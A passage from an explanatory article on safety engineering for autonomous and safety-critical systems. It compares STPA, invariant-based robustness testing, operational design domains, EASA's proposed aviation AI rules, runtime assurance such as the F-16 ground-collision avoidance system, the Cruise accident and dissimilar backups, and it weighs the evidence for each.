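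| The car brakes too late | It waits a second to rule out a false alarm | Start slowing while confirming |
| The car releases the brakes too soon | The obstacle drops out of the sensors' view | Stay stopped until the space around and under the car is known to be clear |

A fault tree produces a probability, whereas STPA produces text for the specification. The first two requirements conflict, because a car that brakes for everything will sometimes brake for a shadow. STPA exposes such conflicts but does not resolve them. The analyst still has to think of the examples, and the first row is easier to fill in for someone who has read about the Tempe crash than it would have been for Uber's engineers before it.

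Several comparisons that favour STPA come from people who developed it or build tools for it. Leveson and colleagues applied it to an aircraft wheel brake system that an aviation standard uses as its worked example, and reported hazards that the standard's analysis had missed. But that analysis was meant to illustrate a procedure, and a real assessment would go deeper. At the University of Stuttgart, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner, who also produced software for STPA, had 21 students analyse three systems with different methods. The students identified more software safety requirements with STPA than with fault trees, but took longer.

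The Electric Power Research Institute, which works for the electricity industry, ran a better test in which specialists applied several methods to a nuclear plant design. By Leveson's account, only STPA found a scenario that had already occurred at a real plant, and the analysts did not know about that event, so hindsight could not have influenced them. One event is a small sample, though. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part can fail and traces the consequences. The two methods gave similar results for a car's collision avoidance system, a less favourable finding for STPA.

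STPA is probably better than fault trees at prompting people to write missing software requirements. None of these studies measured accidents, and a longer list of hazards may contain more trivial ones.

### Feeding robots bad data

Engineers can also test the requirements they find on paper. In *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues (2021) took recordings of messages between a robot's components, altered some of the values and replayed them. Ordinary robustness tests of this kind check for software crashes. The team also checked invariants, conditions that must always hold, such as a speed limit.

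Testers found 27 bugs in an unmanned ground vehicle. They caught 22 of these only by checking invariants, which are safety rules the vehicle must always obey. In these cases, the software kept running while the vehicle broke the rules. All nine systems that the team reports on had at least one such bug. Of the five proprietary systems, only the ground vehicle had a concrete safety specification from its developers. For the others, the testers worked out simple limits from the documentation or from normal behaviour.

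Even a speed limit is easy to specify wrongly. Suppose a robot rejects any command above 5 metres per second. It will accept −20, which sends it backwards at four times the limit. It will also accept "not a number", a value computers use for undefined results, because every comparison with that value is false. Negative or undefined speeds got past the limits of several systems. In a drone platform, the speed in each of two directions stayed within the limit while the drone's actual speed exceeded it. With a limit of 5 metres per second in each direction, a drone moving at 4 both north and east would be allowed, though its actual speed would be √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7.

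The testers warned the developers of an assistance robot that its arm could hit its own body. The developers did not fix the bug, and the arm later hit the body, damaging the tool at its end beyond repair. The share of 22 out of 27 cannot be generalised, because it comes from one vehicle, tested by the people who designed the testing technique. Altered messages can reproduce inputs that nobody foresaw, but the invariants detect only violations of limits that somebody thought of.

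### Setting the limits of the domain

Developers can also keep a system away from conditions they have not prepared it for by defining its operational design domain, a structured list of the conditions it is designed to operate in. Standards for cars divide this list into branches such as roads, weather and traffic, and engineers set a limit for each item. The car needs a way to measure each condition and a planned response when the limit is passed. "Rain below 5 millimetres an hour" is usable if the car has a rain sensor or a weather feed and engineers have decided what it does when the rain gets heavier. Engineers can't use "no unusual road layouts" as a limit, because no sensor measures how unusual a layout is.

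The standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards in road vehicles that arise without any malfunction. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Confirm by testing that the car copes | Change the design, or exclude the scenario from the domain |
| Unknown | No action possible or needed | Search for these, so that they become known |

Development should shrink both the known and unknown unsafe areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. Discovering a scenario only moves it from unknown to known, and the risk stays the same until somebody changes the car or its operating domain. Waymo changed the domain first, keeping its taxis off fast roads that were likely to flood.

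Testing cannot show that every unsafe scenario has been found, so the standard leaves developers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk and argue that they have met them. No one appears to have published a comparison of crash rates for cars developed with and without the standard.

### Europe's proposed rules for AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to apply a similar discipline to machine learning in aviation, including aircraft and air traffic control. On 10 November 2025 it published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it presents as its response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people.

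EASA's proposal, as described in its statements in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, would require developers to define each system's operational domain, show that the training and test data represent it, assess the risks, measure performance in service and detect deviations. It also addresses how a system behaves on data outside that domain. It bars systems from learning while they operate, so any update must go through a controlled change process, and it initially limits how critical an AI system's function can be. Anyone overseeing a system must have a workable role, and EASA (2026) warned Asian and Pacific regulators that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

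These were still proposals in late 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) schedules the decision on the general specifications for 2027. It also scheduled consultation for early 2026 on a second proposal, which will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation, but EASA had not published that proposal by September. In June, EASA (2026) released separate draft guidance on more advanced automation, including operations with no person present.

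EASA's existing guidance calls for evidence that there are no safety gaps within the range of conditions the system is designed for. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes the method the guidance suggests, which is to divide that range into small blocks and check the data in each. Ten parameters with five bands each give 5¹⁰ blocks, or almost ten million. Many will be empty because their conditions cannot physically occur together, and others because nobody collected the data, so somebody has to tell the two apart. If icing is not one of the parameters, every block can contain data even though none of it comes from aircraft with ice.

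EASA sets objectives but does not prescribe tools or methods for meeting them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure that starts from descriptions of how people will use the system, including scenarios outside its intended conditions. Engineers then write a table of conditions for the whole system and a more detailed one for the part that learns. EASA calls only the second table an operational design domain, while the car industry uses that term for the whole vehicle. Applied to a collision avoidance system, the procedure produced a more detailed domain than earlier attempts had. The added detail gives engineers more to check but does not show that the list of conditions is complete.

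### A simple controller with the power to override

In runtime assurance, engineers surround a complex controller that may contain mistakes with simpler parts they can verify. One part monitors the system, and another is a backup controller with a limited job, such as levelling an aircraft's wings. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed an early version, called Simplex, in the 1990s.

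The monitor has to act before the system reaches a forbidden state, such as contact with the ground. A state is recoverable if switching to the backup at that moment would keep the system out of every forbidden state from then on. The monitor lets the complex controller act only if the next state is certain to be recoverable, and otherwise hands over to the backup. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays safe, because at each step either it moves to another recoverable state or the backup takes over while the current state is still recoverable. This argument holds however badly the complex controller behaves, but it depends on the backup, the list of forbidden states, the sensors and the prediction of the next state.

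The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter works in this way, with a human pilot as the complex controller. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. At the last moment when a recovery can still succeed, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their aims, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. The system therefore waits until after a pilot would normally have pulled up, and the pilot can override it.

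A simplified calculation shows how its boundary works. Let v be the speed, γ the dive angle, t the time needed to roll level, n the strength of the pull-up in multiples of gravity, and g the acceleration due to gravity. The height lost in a recovery is roughly

v t sin γ + v²(1 − cos γ) / (g(n − 1)).

An aircraft diving at 250 metres per second and 30 degrees, with one second to roll and a pull-up of 5 g, needs 125 + 214 = 339 metres of height to recover. With a margin of 50 metres, the monitor has to start the recovery at 389 metres. If the aircraft is carrying a heavy load and manages only 4 g, it needs 410 metres and hits the ground even though the monitor acted as specified. The same would happen if the terrain were 60 metres higher than the map shows. The boundary is a specification that depends on environment assumptions about the aircraft and the map.

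The US Air Force began using the system on F-16s in 2014. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin, which makes the aircraft, credited it with saving about a dozen F-16s and their pilots. In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled the aircraft out of a steep dive. Few safety measures have such clear evidence, because it is usually hard to know what would have happened without them. Here, an aircraft diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot would very likely have crashed. A full assessment would also need counts of equipped aircraft that still hit the ground and of needless recoveries.

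Automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars provides evidence on a larger scale. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body funded by insurers, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without it. Cars that had both a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often. Cicchino adjusted for several differences between drivers, and although drivers who choose such equipment may be more careful, that is unlikely to explain the whole reduction.

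An override can also cause an accident. The stall protection that pushed the nose down on Qantas 72 and on the A321 near Bilbao was a fairly simple controller that could overrule the pilots, and it acted on false readings. An engineer who adds an override therefore has to weigh the accidents it will prevent against those it will cause. Overrides are unusually well suited to preventing ground collisions. The forbidden state is obvious, the terrain seldom moves, and pulling up is nearly always the right response, whereas driving has no single manoeuvre that is right so often.

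### The Cruise accident of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but ran over her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The specified response to a side impact was to pull over, so the taxi set off again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

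Pulling over is a sensible fallback after most minor collisions, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may be hit again or block an ambulance. Engineers call the resulting state a minimal risk condition. Here, pulling over was less risky than staying put only if the software had classified the collision correctly and nobody was under the car, and the software could not reliably check either. An analyst working through the fourth row of the braking table would have questioned these assumptions, at least if they had considered that a person could disappear beneath the bumper.

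California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because officials said the company had withheld information about the dragging. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a similar collision. It estimated that, without the change, a collision with a comparable risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven about five million miles without anyone at the wheel. At those rates, a fleet would have a 5% to 39% chance of having such a collision in that distance, so a clean record before the accident would have been weak evidence that the fallback was safe.

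Staying still also relies on the assumption that the car has stopped somewhere safe, when it might be on a railway crossing or have a wheel on somebody's leg. A fallback that suits most failures will occasionally be the worst choice. Engineers can reduce that risk by having the car check its surroundings before each movement, or by requiring a person to approve the first movement after a collision. However, a remote assistant can see only what the cameras show.

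### Backups built differently

Aircraft makers vary the design of their backups to avoid a shared mistake like the one on Ariane 501. The Airbus A320 has two types of flight control computer, from different suppliers and with different processors, and it keeps mechanical links to the rudder and the stabiliser. Boeing gave each main flight computer on the 777 three kinds of processor and used three compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. The source code was the same for all three, so this arrangement protects against faults in the processors and compilers but not against a wrong requirement.

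The Space Shuttle ran the same program on four computers and a backup written by another company on a fifth. Crews never had to switch to the backup in flight, so nobody can tell from its record whether it would have saved a shuttle. A timing error stopped the first launch attempt, in April 1981, by keeping the backup from synchronising with the other four computers. The error had about a one in 67 chance of appearing each time the crew started the computers. Adding a different system also adds an interface, where engineers can make mistakes too.

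Different teams may misunderstand the same parts of a problem, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. A backup with a simpler task or different sensors is more likely to help than a second implementation of the same specification.

Some backups guard only against a known weakness. ACAS X, a newer collision avoidance system, looks up its advice to pilots in a precalculated table that is hard to fit on certified aircraft computers. Werner and colleagues explain that a neural network can compress the table with some loss, and that a hybrid design called a Safety Net keeps the compressed data faithful to the original. The Safety Net therefore also preserves any bad advice in the original table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of certification methods for machine learning that found no single method sufficient at all levels of criticality. Formal verification, runtime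 monitoring and architectural restrictions each met only some of the objectives.

### Design principles for unpredicted events

All these methods work better when somebody has described the danger. Marron and colleagues propose features that might help when nobody has. A robot could probe an unknown object, for example by gently pushing a box in its way to find out whether it is empty. It could detect that it keeps returning to the same state and try something else. A driverless taxi could have a general responsibility for its passenger, so that if it cannot finish the trip, it arranges another way to get there instead of stopping. Passers-by should be able to warn or help a machine that has not detected that it is in trouble, even if only by contacting its owner using the details on a printed label.

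Some of these features have to be in the design from the start. A delivery robot that will probe boxes needs an arm, even if its normal deliveries don't require one. Marron and colleagues also discuss letting a system record an object's properties without first classifying it. If Uber's software had stored the pedestrian's position and speed separately from her label, it could have tracked her across the road without classifying her.

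Before a system enters service, its designers can look for situations they missed by imagining it in a harsher environment. A team building a self-driving car for quiet suburbs might picture it in a medieval alley full of tourists, then ask which of the problems there could also occur in the suburbs. They might think of a street festival or a crowd outside a school.

Marron and colleagues present their list as preliminary. It came from discussions with scientists and professionals and from a student workshop, and they did not test whether systems with these features have fewer accidents. Later events show that the features need limits. For example, Marron and colleagues suggest that a car in an empty lane beside a long queue should copy the queuing drivers, because its lane is probably blocked. But in Austin in January 2026, five human drivers passed a stopped school bus, and a car that copied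 them would have broken the law. Asking for help is also on the list, and it led to a shortage of remote staff during the San Francisco power cut.

### Outcomes and expert judgement

The methods differ greatly in how directly anyone has measured their benefit.

| Method | Best available evidence | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16 | About a dozen aircraft saved | Accidents prevented |
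| Automatic emergency braking | About half as many crashes into the vehicle ahead | Accidents prevented |
| Tests with invariants | 22 of 27 bugs in one vehicle found only this way | Faults found |
| STPA | Experiments with students, and one comparison in which analysts did not know the answer | Hazards and requirements found |
| Dissimilar backups | Experiments on shared errors, and long service without a comparison group | Faults shared |
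| ISO 21448, EASA's proposal, and the principles of Marron and colleagues | Agreement among specialists | No measured benefit |

Each method whose effect on accidents has been measured addresses one kind of accident that designers could name in advance. These methods can still help when the cause is new, since the F-16 system does not depend on why the aircraft is diving. Broad methods such as hazard analysis are harder to measure. When a hazard analysis works, an engineer changes a requirement and the accident does not happen, so researchers cannot count the accidents it prevented. Companies that do careful hazard analysis probably also test more and hire better engineers, which makes it hard to credit the analysis for a good safety record.

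Lack of evidence about outcomes is therefore a poor reason to drop a method, particularly a cheap one. But regulators could learn more than they do now by repeating the nuclear industry's comparison. They hold unpublished failure reports and the design documents from before each failure. They could give those documents to several teams, each using a different method, and count how many of the real failures each team predicted and how many false leads it produced.
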